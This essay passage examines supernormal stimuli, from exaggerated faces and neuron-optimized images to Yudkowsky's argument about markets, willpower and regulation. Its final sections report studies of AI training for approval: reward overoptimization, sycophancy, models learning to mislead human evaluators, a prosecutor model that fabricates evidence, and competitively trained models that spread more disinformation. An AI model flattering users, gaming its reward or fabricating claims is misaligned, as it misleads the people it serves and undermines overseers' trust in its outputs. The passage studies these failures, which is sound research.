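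This looks much like the gull experiments, since the cue is graded and the response keeps rising past the attractive average. But an average of 15 faces is less extreme than many of the faces that went into it. If a single measurement determined attractiveness and followed a bell curve, the top quarter of faces would lie an average of 1.27 standard deviations from the mean, and a 50% exaggeration would raise this to 1.9. About one woman in 35 would have a natural face more extreme than that. In reality many measurements contribute and ratings are noisy, so the exaggeration along any one of them was probably smaller. The experiment showed that people prefer something other than the average face, but not that they prefer a face no woman could have. Viewers also lost nothing by their choice.

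Larger distortions can put people off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots and dolls more as they look more human, until the likeness is close but imperfect and people suddenly find it repellent. He called this dip the uncanny valley. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, note that more than two-thirds of studies of the effect have found it. In their own experiment, 136 people rated ten kinds of picture for eeriness and coldness, and they rated faces with distorted proportions as more uncanny than normal ones.

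Diel and MacDorman's results with distorted faces suggest that a response to faces can't keep rising indefinitely. Distortion isn't quite the same as exaggeration, though, since they weren't trying to make the faces prettier. They also cite evidence that the same change in proportions is eerier on a realistic face than on a crude one, which would explain why people accept enormous eyes on a doll or a cartoon character but recoil from them on a realistic human face.

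One of the two theories that did best in their experiment attributes the effect to expertise. Someone who has seen thousands of faces notices small changes in the usual distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. This fits the argument that varied experience limits a response in every direction, as Tinbergen supposed it did for cichlids that grew up with their own species. People have far more practice with human faces than with dolls, so an exaggerated human face is less likely to please them than an exaggerated doll.

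### Pictures made for single neurons

Neuroscientists have come closest to a clean test of the response itself by measuring the activity of neurons instead of behaviour. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region that helps them recognise objects. They showed a monkey a batch of pictures, each generated by a neural network from a list of numbers. They kept the lists whose pictures made a neuron fire most, mixed and altered them to make the next batch, and repeated this over many generations.

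The researchers did not have to guess which feature the neuron responded to. The pictures began as grey textures and turned into blurred combinations of shape and colour, some of which looked a little like faces or animals and others like nothing in particular. The best of them often made the neuron fire more than any photograph the researchers tried.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) fitted a network to predict how neurons in visual area V4 respond to natural images. They then used it to design pictures that should make each recording site respond as strongly as possible. When they showed these pictures to monkeys, the sites typically responded about 40% more strongly than they did to the most effective natural image in the set.

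There is a strong case that these experiments meet the first two parts of the test. The search raises the response step by step, and the final picture produces a stronger response than a large sample of natural pictures. The experiments can't show that it beats every natural picture, because the few hundred photographs tested may not have included the most effective one. A 40% increase in a neuron's firing also doesn't show that the monkey wants something 40% more. The researchers didn't test whether the animals would rather look at these pictures than at food or another monkey, and responding to the pictures caused the animals no loss that could be measured.

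In people, the effect so far seems smaller and less general. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with a brain scanner, which records the combined activity of many neurons. Pictures that their model had chosen or designed to excite a region did excite it more than average pictures did. But designed pictures outperformed the best natural photographs in only two regions, one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies, and a second experiment replicated only the result for faces.

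Results for language are similar. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a model of the brain's language areas to pick sentences from a huge collection of text. The sentences picked to raise activity produced about 86% more than ordinary ones. They tended to be odd in grammar or meaning without being gibberish, since plain sentences and strings of nonsense both drew weaker responses. Because every sentence came from existing text, this increase did not require going outside the natural range.

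## The 2007 argument that markets outrun adaptation, and the record since

A laboratory can show that people respond more strongly to one meal or picture than to another. It can't show what happens when thousands of firms compete for the same people's money and attention over decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up that question on 16 March 2007 in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, an essay about consumer products. (He later used the same idea in arguments about AI.)

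Yudkowsky begins with at least three people who died after playing online video games for days without rest. He asks how a product could be so absorbing that someone who had played for 57 hours would choose another hour over food or sleep. His answer has six premises.

1. People's desires follow cues that marked good things in the environment of their ancestors.
2. Firms can make those cues stronger than anything in that environment. Yudkowsky's example is the candy bar, which he describes as lying far outside the data that shaped the human sense of taste.
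3. A firm gains by being slightly more tempting than its rivals. A game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers.
4. Firms have no equally strong incentive to make the product good for the buyer, because buyers can't taste healthfulness.
5. Resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of willpower, which evolved to deal with weaker temptations.
6. Regulators advance their careers by attacking harms dramatic enough for the newspapers, and neglect products that do a little harm to many people.

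If all this is true, firms will keep strengthening temptations after the temptations have begun to hurt customers, and people can't count on self-restraint or the law to stop this. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone should ban advertisements for chocolate cookies and leaves the question open. He doesn't conclude that governments should step in, and he adds that a problem can be real even if no government can fix it.

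Yudkowsky's claims about ancestral cues follow the ordinary supernormal-stimulus model, but he adds competition, which gives firms a reason to keep exaggerating those cues. Barrett's book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) applies the model to more of life, including television and war, but relies less on competition than on how slowly instincts change. The advice in the title of her last chapter, "Get Off the Plaster Egg", only makes sense if people can recognize supernormal stimuli. Reviewing the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, Daniel Akst called it timely but complained that Barrett hadn't weighed the harms of supernormal stimuli against their often substantial benefits. The complaint applies to Yudkowsky's essay too, since millions of people have enjoyed video games without harm.

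### Genes against product cycles

Yudkowsky gives no figures for how quickly people could evolve resistance. The breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict the results of selection, makes the comparison explicit:

R = h²S

The strength of selection, S, is how far the average parent, counting each parent once per child, differs from the average member of the population. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that passes to the children. R is the resulting change in the population's average over one generation.

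If resistance to temptation has a heritability of 0.4, and parents are on average 0.05 standard deviations more resistant than the population, average resistance rises by 0.02 standard deviations a generation. A rise of one standard deviation then takes 50 generations, or about 1,250 years at 25 years per generation. These figures and the others in the table are illustrative, and the table keeps the heritability at 0.4.

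| Selection per generation (standard deviations) | Shift per generation | Years to shift by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.002 | 12,500 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 125 |

If a firm makes its product 5% more tempting every year, the product will be about 3.4 times as tempting (1.05²⁵) after 25 years, or one human generation. Even if selection were as strong as in the bottom row, people would shift by only a fifth of a standard deviation in that time.

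The argument is right that evolution is slow, and if anything it overstates evolution's speed. Selection works only through the number of children people have, so it acts very weakly against a diet that causes heart disease at 65. Black snakes adapted to cane toads because a toad could kill a young snake before it bred.

The market side of the comparison is much less well supported. Yudkowsky's 5% is an advantage over rivals at one moment, and treating it as a yearly rate requires an extra assumption. No one has defined a unit of temptation that would let researchers check that rate. Growth of 5% a year also can't continue for long, because over 1,250 years it would multiply temptation by about 3 × 10²⁶. If products approach a ceiling at twice today's level and close 5% of the remaining gap each year, they will be about 1.7 times as tempting after 25 years. A ceiling is at least plausible,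 because the gull chicks' response to thicker rods and larger patches levelled off or fell.

Market change and genetic adaptation are also measured in different units. The calculations show that products can change within one human lifetime and genes can't, but they don't show how strong a temptation a given amount of resistance would offset.

### Candy bars and honey

Yudkowsky's claim that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment is wrong if each ingredient is considered separately. Honey, which hunter-gatherers ate, is about 80% sugar, whereas a typical chocolate bar is closer to half. The fatty tissue of a large animal also has a far higher proportion of fat than any candy.

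The claim is more plausible for sugar and fat combined, since an adult forager would rarely have found so much of both in one mouthful. But a rare combination isn't necessarily more attractive, and there is little evidence on whether this one is. In Hall's hospital trial, people took in more calories when eating ultra-processed food but didn't rate it as significantly more pleasant.

Besides taste, the candy bar also differs from honey in that it costs little, keeps for months, and can be had without facing bees. Lorenz's cat, which met an endless supply of ordinary mice, may be a better model for the person at the vending machine than the goose with its soccer ball.

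### What competition rewards

A firm's incentive to make its product more tempting depends on how readily customers switch. If two firms divide a market in proportion to how tempting their products are, a firm with a 5% advantage gets 51.2% of the market. To take half of its rival's customers, as Yudkowsky imagines, it would need 75%. That would happen if market shares were proportional to temptation raised to a power of about 22, so that many customers switched over a barely noticeable difference. Some markets may work that way, especially where people want to use whatever their friends use. In most markets, a small improvement brings a small gain, but firms still have a reason to make it.

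Several readers thought firms would stop well before killing anyone. A commenter called mtraven predicted that games would evolve to be safer as well as more addictive, perhaps by forcing players to take breaks, because dead customers stop paying. Another, whom a later commenter called Riley, replied that deaths are bad for the industry but not for the individual company. He imagined a popular game that kills 10% of its players a year, and a more entertaining one that kills 15% but captures the whole market.

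A rough calculation shows when he is right. If nobody joins or quits, a player of the less deadly game pays for 10 years on average, and a player of the deadlier one for about 6.7. Two firms that split the market equally with the less deadly game each collect 5 years of fees per player in the market. If one firm switches to the deadlier game and wins every player, it collects 6.7, while the industry's total falls from 10 to 6.7. But if it wins only half of its rival's players, it collects 75% of 6.7, or about 5, and gains nothing by switching.

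Games hardly ever kill people, but the same calculation applies to customers who go broke or quit in disgust. One reader had never bought World of Warcraft, a large online game, because he strongly suspected that he would become addicted. He argued that if enough addiction-prone people do the same, the most addictive games will lose sales. Such avoidance does limit the incentive to make games addictive, but it only protects people who see the danger before they start.

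Yudkowsky's claim that firms have no equal incentive to be good for their customers is fair but incomplete. A shopper learns within a second whether a snack tastes good and may never learn what it did to his arteries. But once the harm is obvious, customers will pay to avoid it, and firms sell sugar-free drinks and weight-loss drugs to people whom other firms have tempted. Yudkowsky's essay closes by suggesting that birth rates might fall because the market supplies ever more tempting alternatives to children, while changing diapers gets no more attractive. One reader raised a similar objection to this, pointing out that disposable diapers with sticky tabs are a great improvement on cloth and pins.

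### The trouble with willpower as a fuel

In 2007 many psychologists shared Yudkowsky's view of willpower. They believed that a person who has just used self-control on one task does worse on the next task that needs it, an effect they called *ego depletion*. An early meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect, but later ones cast doubt on whether it existed.

In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the ego-depletion effect on 2,141 people with one standard procedure. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a second attempt, in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people, each laboratory using one of two procedures. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, again not significant. At that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 52% of rested people,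 where 50% would mean no difference.

The dispute isn't over. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the 23 laboratories had used a weak version of the task. In the original, participants formed a habit of crossing out every letter *e* on a page, then had to override it under complicated new rules. The replication kept the complicated rules but skipped the step that formed the habit. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the 36-laboratory test is inconclusive. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a significant effect among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, but the effect size was only 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding participants who might have answered at random.

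Roy Baumeister introduced the idea in 1998. In *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), he and his co-authors maintain that its replicability is now well established, particularly with longer and more tiring tasks. They have also revised the theory to say that people conserve willpower rather than simply run out of it. Even on their account, the large preregistered tests found far less than a reader in 2007 would have expected. These results are too weak to support Yudkowsky's suggestion that superstimuli drain willpower much faster than ancestral temptations did. He offered it as plausible, and none of these studies tested it.

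His argument can hold even if willpower doesn't run out with use. Firms only need customers who sometimes give in to temptation, and economists have a simpler explanation of why people do.

### Can people buy self-control?

The account is *present bias*, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a treat gives 10 units of pleasure when eaten and causes 15 units of discomfort a month later. Someone who counts anything in the future at 60% of its value counts that discomfort as 9, so he eats the treat today. If you ask him now about eating a treat next year, both amounts lie in the future and shrink to 6 and 9, so he would rather not eat it. When next year arrives, the pleasure is immediate and counts as 10 again, so he eats it.

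If he knows this about himself, he will give up as many as 3 units now for something that keeps next year's treat out of reach, but if he thinks he will resist, he will give up nothing.

This was the basis of the most substantial reply to the essay, a comment pointing out that people who find candy too tempting can choose to work in places without candy machines. The commenter wrote that economists keep finding in their models that such ways of buying self-control are good enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. The commenter was almost certainly the economist Robin Hanson, because the next person to challenge the comment addresses its author as Robin, and Hanson made the same case in his own post, *Bias on Self-Control Bias*. He argues there that paternalism doesn't help people who know about their self-control problems and can commit themselves in advance.

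Hanson cites *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002), which models how people with present bias develop addictions. The paper concludes that in realistic conditions, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severe addiction only when people are partly unaware of them. Awareness doesn't always help, though, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow anyway has less reason to hold out today.

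Hanson doubted that people underestimate the problem, and suspected that many overestimate it. A reader, Paul Gowder, asked whether the number of deeply unhappy addicts wasn't good evidence that people underestimate it. It is suggestive, but addicts are the people for whom things went worst, so we can't infer from them what most people believe about themselves.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) ran a better test. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their phone use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid some participants to cut down for three weeks, which reduced use by 56 minutes a day. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests it was partly habit. Other participants got an app that let them set daily limits on their own future use, but were not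 paid to set them. This group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, about 16%.

Hanson was right that people will accept help with self-control when someone offers it. A person with no self-control problem gains nothing from a limit, and these participants set limits that they then ran into. But Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. Hanson's own sources expect harm under those conditions. The Allcott model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems. Unlike the 22-minute figure, that estimate depends on the model, and it leaves more than two-thirds of use to ordinary choice.

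### When quitting alone doesn't help

Hanson's remedy fails altogether for a different kind of bad product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured what US college students would pay to keep access to TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. Almost all users would pay something, which economists usually take to mean that a product benefits them. But when the researchers accounted for the harm of being the only one left out, they found a loss instead of a benefit, and many students who used a platform preferred that it didn't exist. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter's summary of the 2024 version, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off.

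A person can be willing to pay for something and still want it abolished. Suppose that, compared with a world without TikTok, a student's life is 5 points worse if she and her friends all use it, and 20 points worse if all her friends use it and she doesn't. She would give up to 15 points to keep her account and up to 5 to get rid of the platform. An app that locked her out of TikTok would make her worse off, regardless of her willpower.

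This result doesn't by itself show that superstimuli are to blame, because the trap can arise without an exaggerated cue. A dull platform that everyone used for party invitations could trap people in the same way. The study does support Yudkowsky's broader point that sales are poor evidence of benefit, at least for the college students who took part. Brookings (2026) limits the finding to those students in its brief on the experiment, and older users with fewer friends on TikTok may feel no such pressure.

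### Adapting without genes

People can adapt in much less than 1,250 years. A commenter on the 2007 essay gave the example of distilled liquor, which he said people seriously abused for several generations wherever it was new, before they partly adapted. A few generations is too short for much genetic change, so if he is right, most of the adaptation was probably in customs about when and how much to drink.

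Taxes can work faster still. Britain announced a tax on sugary soft drinks in 2016 and began charging it in 2018. Peter Scarborough and colleagues estimated that by early 2019, 15% of drinks had enough sugar to be taxed, compared with the 49% that would have had that much without the tax. Manufacturers had changed the recipes, so customers got less sugar without having to resist anything. In 2016, Chile began requiring black warning labels on sugary and fatty foods and restricted how firms could advertise them to children. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues found that purchases of sugary drinks then fell by about 24%.

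Regulators have acted on sugar in soft drinks, the kind of low-grade harm that Yudkowsky expected them to neglect, so his premise about them was too pessimistic. It still fairly describes how a lot of regulation begins. One commenter predicted that legislators would try to regulate games after a sufficiently prominent death, or once everyone knew somebody who had lost a job.

Age limits have a weaker record. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days, and in 2021 it cut the limit to three hours in an ordinary week. David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common after the 2019 rule, although their data combined adults with children. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms since December 2025, but the ban is too recent to show much about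 its effect on their health.

Courts have also begun to make addictive design a legal risk for firms. Another reader of the essay suggested that a company would have a reason to make safer games if it were liable for the deaths they caused. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that thousands of lawsuits have accused social media companies of designing their platforms to be addictive, and that in March 2026 the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for doing so. If other courts follow, making a platform 5% more tempting could cost more than it earns. But the decision came 19 years after the essay, and by then the companies had redesigned their platforms many times. An essay on the same theme, *The age of superstimuli* (2018), argues that defences of this kind lag far behind the products and that the problem will get worse before it improves.

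One adaptation has come from medicine. Semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. John Wilding and colleagues (2021) tested it in a trial of almost 2,000 adults. Those who took it lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American adults who had used injections of semaglutide or similar drugs to lose weight rose from 5.8% in early 2024 to 12.4% in 2025.

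The drug changes the person's response to the candy bar without changing the candy bar. The profit motive that Yudkowsky blamed for the candy bar also produced the drug, because many people with a problem make a large market for a remedy. But the drug's effect lasts only while people take it. In a follow-up of the trial, participants regained two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping.

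### What the trends can't identify

Obesity among American adults rose from 30.5% in 1999–2000 to 42.4% in 2017–2018, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and was 40.3% in its 2021–2023 survey. Gallup, which uses self-reported height and weight, recorded a fall from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. About 16% of adults worldwide were obese in 2022, according to the World Health Organization.

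Yudkowsky's argument predicts the long rise in obesity, but the rise could also be explained by food becoming cheaper, softer and denser in calories, or by people sitting more. A trend in weight reflects the combined effects of temptation, price, habit and medicine. Obesity could fall while firms made food more tempting every year, if enough people were taking semaglutide, and it could rise even if food became no more tempting.

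Only about one adult in twenty in Japan is obese by the same standard, even though Japanese shops are full of candy bars. So exaggerated cues clearly aren't sufficient for an obesity epidemic, though they may still be necessary.

Figures for gaming are less reliable, because researchers disagree about what to count. Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated the worldwide rate of gaming disorder at about 3%, or 2% in the studies with better samples. *Internet Gaming Addiction*, an editorial in a psychiatric journal, warns that far more people meet the proposed criteria than suffer any distress, so the diagnosis may treat normal enthusiasm as illness. There are no comparable figures from 2007 to show whether the problem has grown. If the rate is 2% or 3%, most players have no disorder. That would mean the sweet spot Yudkowsky thought competition would destroy, where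 most players have fun and an unlucky few lose their jobs, has lasted fairly well.

He was right that firms can profit from products that leave many of their users worse off, and that genetic evolution is far too slow to help. The collapse in his title is much less well supported. It requires every kind of adaptation to be slow, but British soft drink makers changed their recipes in about three years.

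## Training experiments: AI systems optimized for human approval

Training a chatbot for human approval is like a snack company's search for products that tempt its customers. The company's search takes years of product launches, but training is much faster because a reward model can score an answer as soon as the language model writes it. If the supernormal-stimulus model applies, approval and quality should rise together at first, because people usually pick the better of two answers. Later, the system should find answers that win more approval than they deserve, and past some point quality should fall while approval keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimization*.

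Testing the prediction requires a measure of quality that training doesn't use. For most questions, the obvious measure is the careful judgement of many people, which is expensive to collect repeatedly during training.

### A large model in place of the judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimized a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score of its answers.

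They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model itself. Either way, KL divergence measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model, and *d* is the square root of that divergence. The gold score *R*, counted from the starting model's average, followed a different curve for each method:

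Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

The first curve expands to αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Beyond that peak, harder selection makes the answers worse, and at d = α/β they are no better than the starting model's. The second curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and its gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of that peak.

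For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve gives these scores.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Best-of-*n* would have to choose among about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. It is a mild optimizer because it can only pick answers that the starting model might have written. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step builds on the model that the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, although reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-*n* to produce either the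 gains or the losses.

The best-of-*n* formula was chosen using data with *n* up to 1,000 and then tested up to 60,000, where its predictions were still accurate. This is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to all the results afterwards.

Ordinary noise in the proxies can't explain the decline, because noise can weaken the link between score and quality but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, an effect known as the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

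This experiment tests whether a reward model, rather than a person, over-responds. It leaves out any difference between the answers people pick and the answers that serve them, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model shares some of the proxies' blind spots, it will miss some bad answers, and true quality may peak earlier than the curves suggest.

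### Later measurements

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits this method when GPT-4's choices between answers replace the gold score. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so these results are better evidence that the score rises and then falls than that it follows the exact formula. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

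A more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. The main change has been in the understanding of how much human data helps. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they found no simple rule for how much better.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule, in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded each proxy's highest gold score. When the labels had no noise, the curve for comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak score.

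The logarithm makes improvement expensive. On their curve, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the peak by a certain amount. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 4,000 times as many as the largest set. (For the smallest proxies, a curve without the square root fitted almost equally well, and on that curve the second step would need only another 500-fold increase.)

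Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and they used no human labels. Their rule still needs to be tested with human raters and while training a model.

### What human judges over-reward

When people judge an AI system's responses, they may favour agreement. That cue would then encourage *sycophancy*, the system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what is warranted.

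*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used the features to predict which answer people had picked. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a pick, other things being equal. Truthful answers were also more likely to be picked.

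*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this account and narrowed it. It compared picked and rejected answers in three collections, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Picked answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Preferring agreement after making a correct statement isn't a mistake. Comparisons like these could produce sycophancy only in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and the instructions to raters. They also don't show whether people prefer effusive agreement to ordinary agreement, which a test for a supernormal stimulus would need to show.

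Approval can also be misplaced because the judges can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a model on questions about long texts and on programming problems, both of which have checkable answers. People evaluated the model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. Their approval rose more than correctness did. They also became more likely to accept a wrong answer, even on questions that the model got wrong both times. The evaluators had to rely on features that usually accompany a correct answer, and training strengthened those features without making the answers correct.

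The same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues reported that training on user feedback could produce manipulation aimed at the users most susceptible to it. This kind of failure is easy to miss because average quality hardly changes if most users still get ordinary, helpful answers. Companies train on such feedback, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

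### Training a prosecutor

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, a persuasion game built from 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model acts as prosecutor and sends three messages to another, which acts as juror and reports how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, and the researchers count anything the prosecutor adds to it as a fabrication.

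In the harder version of the game, a sceptical juror starts with a 10% probability of conviction. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised this probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability by 86 points, to about 96%, and the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained prosecutor fabricated at least one claim in 73% of games with a neutral juror and in nearly all games with the sceptical one.

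The reward didn't distinguish between lying and honest persuasion. Honest persuasion worked too, since logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Training strengthened whatever was easy to find and effective. The habit of lying carried over to two games that weren't part of the training, one about selling a house and one about nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutor whether its own fabricated claims were true. As training went on, it accepted more of them as true, and it accepted more during a trial than outside one. So some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate deception. Either kind affects the juror in the same way, because additional evidence is normally a good reason to convict, and the prosecutor presented more evidence than the case contained.

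The main experiments trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The juror was also a model. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance as smaller ones. This is some reason to expect similar results at larger scale, but they compared only two sizes.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

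In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a simulated market as the optimizer. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained each model on the ones the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou repeated the experiment with campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

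They measured the gains by comparing each trained model with its untrained version, so a win rate of 50% would mean no change. They measured the harm by having GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages for misrepresentation of the product or for disinformation. The table gives both measurements for the text-feedback version.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
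|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. Some of the invented details were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

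The numbers people usually quote come from the paper's summary, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The third pair comes from a single training run, but the first two each combine results from different runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the run that gained 4.9 points in elections increased disinformation by 26.2%.

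The percentages also don't show how rare the deception was. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, but that was about four more pitches per thousand, and its win rate hardly improved. Its disinformation on social media is the strongest case. It rose by about 30 posts per thousand, and the result varied little when El and Zou repeated the check.

When El and Zou described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, the trained models still won more often, used more populist language in elections and misrepresented products more. On average, though, disinformation in elections didn't increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

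Real people shared at least one of the simulated customers' preferences. Asked which description would make them more likely to buy a product, they chose the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This modest advantage resembles the small edge over competitors that Yudkowsky imagined for an addictive game. Nobody received the products, so the experiment can't show whether buyers would have been worse off. Real customers can also return a product that doesn't match its description, such as a watch case that isn't silicone, and El and Zou suggest that feedback from people who know more than a simulated audience might reduce the deception.

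*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates an agent whose needs follow Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, from shelter up to self-fulfilment. The agent wanders over a grid, remembers which squares meet which need, and returns to the most attractive one it knows. In a supportive world, more attractive squares also satisfy needs faster. The adversarial world adds very attractive squares that satisfy the need for belonging only slowly, as an endless social media feed might. Lehman predicted that the agent would spend more time on these squares and flourish less. That follows almost directly from the rules, since the agent can't learn to distrust an attractive square. The simulation makes the argument precise, but it isn't evidence about how people behave.

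### What prevents the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing early. Every curve that Gao and colleagues measured has a stretch where the proxy score and true quality rise together, and a developer who stops there gets a better system. Knowing when to stop is harder for a company than it was for Gao and colleagues, who could see where true quality peaked because they had a gold score for every answer. A company has to pay people to judge answers. The theory of Aouad and colleagues offers some guidance, since it implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, but nobody knows exactly how many comparisons are relevant to a given question.

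Gao and colleagues found that, in their experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked only as early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they caution that other settings might give a different result.

Better reward models help more. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had about the same α but a lower β, so quality rose for longer and peaked higher. Collecting fresh comparisons during training also helps. If developers divide a run into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four, so each additional round adds less.

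None of this helps when the raters prefer the worse answer, because a larger reward model would then learn their mistake more accurately. Fixing this requires changing what the training rewards, and the prosecutor experiments tested several ways to do that.

Telling the prosecutor which strategies were forbidden reduced their use at first, but the effect faded as training rewarded them again. Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutor to recognize fabricated evidence. It became almost perfect at this but still used forbidden strategies about as often as before. Subtracting points for each forbidden strategy cut their number by more than half, but persuasiveness rose by only about 27% in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with about 75% in ordinary training. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved both results. But most of the reduction was in pressure and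 threats, and false or distorted claims were harder to remove.

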